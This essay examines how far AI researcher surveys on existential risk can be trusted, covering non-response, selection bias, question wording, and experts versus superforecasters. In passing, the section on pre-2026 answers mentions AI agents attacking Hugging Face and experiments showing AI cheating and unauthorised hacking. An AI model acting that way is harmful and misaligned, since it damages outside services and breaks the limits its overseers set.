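About 85% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 didn't take part, and their opinions could be different. Suppose that only 30% of them would have called Russell's problem at least very important, compared with 54% of respondents. The figure for everyone invited would then be

$$0.15 \times 54\% + 0.85 \times 30\% \approx 34\%.$$

There are good reasons to doubt that the gap is so large. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents so that people without a special interest would take part. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few seem to have quit in annoyance at questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of extinction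 or disempowerment of 5%, the same as the whole group.

That last comparison is good evidence against the suspicion that the headline figure came from people already committed to worrying about AI. Thinking about the subject could still make a difference, because answers can vary a lot around a median of 5%. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes.

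Selection could also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like these may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, as might be expected of people who chose to work on it. Staff at the leading AI companies, who see the newest systems first, are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses.

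Interviews with AI lab employees have a worse selection problem than surveys. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published conversations with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda said at least 10%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety staff are over-represented.

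MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts in AI risk, who thought that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if current trends continued. Specialists know more about these risks, but they may have chosen their field because the risks already worried them. The panel also counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction, and its organisers warn against adding the probabilities.

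### Answers from before the summer of 2026

The fourth wave came out in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024, more than 18 months before agents attacked Hugging Face. They couldn't have taken account of the attack or the other incidents in the summer of 2026, or of most of the experiments on cheating and unauthorised hacking.

In a small survey by the news site Cybernews, nearly 40% of 103 researchers wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. Cybernews questioned them between 1 and 9 October 2026. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and another 34% had said the same of faster progress. The two surveys' questions and samples differ too much to show a trend. In the Cybernews survey, 64%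 found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts gets very different forecasts when it asks nearly the same question in another way. In 2023, some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the probability for particular years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation rather than every task, the forecast moved from 2047 to 2116. In 2024, the forecasts for tasks and occupations were still 56 years apart.

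Answers about small probabilities may depend even more on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which members of the public estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of some rare events as examples. AI researchers are more used to numbers and would probably change their answers less. But a respondent who types 5% may mean only that the danger is small but real, and wouldn't necessarily pay to avoid a one in twenty chance of losing everything.

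The Russell question is less vulnerable to this problem because respondents judge importance rather than give a number. AI Impacts also used nearly the same wording in each wave, so changes in the answers between waves can be informative even when the answers in any one wave are not.

### Building systems and forecasting what they will do

A researcher can learn a great deal about neural networks by training a model to recognise tumours, but that work teaches very little about how a superintelligent agent would behave. Only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that subject experts have often forecast badly.

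Karger and colleagues asked AI experts and superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The superforecasters aren't simply sceptical about AI, since in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* they expected it to succeed at least 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. But they earned their reputations on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting how superintelligent agents will behave.

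The number of researchers who agree is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. If 1,000 of them find Russell's argument convincing after reading the same summary, they have all relied on one argument, and anyone who has already weighed it shouldn't count it another 1,000 times. Agreement among language models can also mean little, because developers train them on much the same writing, which may well include reports of the surveys. Asked the general extinction question, the models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* gave a mean of 10.2%, and their answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did.

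Researchers' opinions are more useful for testing claims about the researchers themselves. AI Impacts notes that people have often said nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the surveys show this is false. Even if all of the 85% who didn't respond to the 2023 survey thought the risk was zero, more than 1,000 published researchers still put it at 10% or higher.
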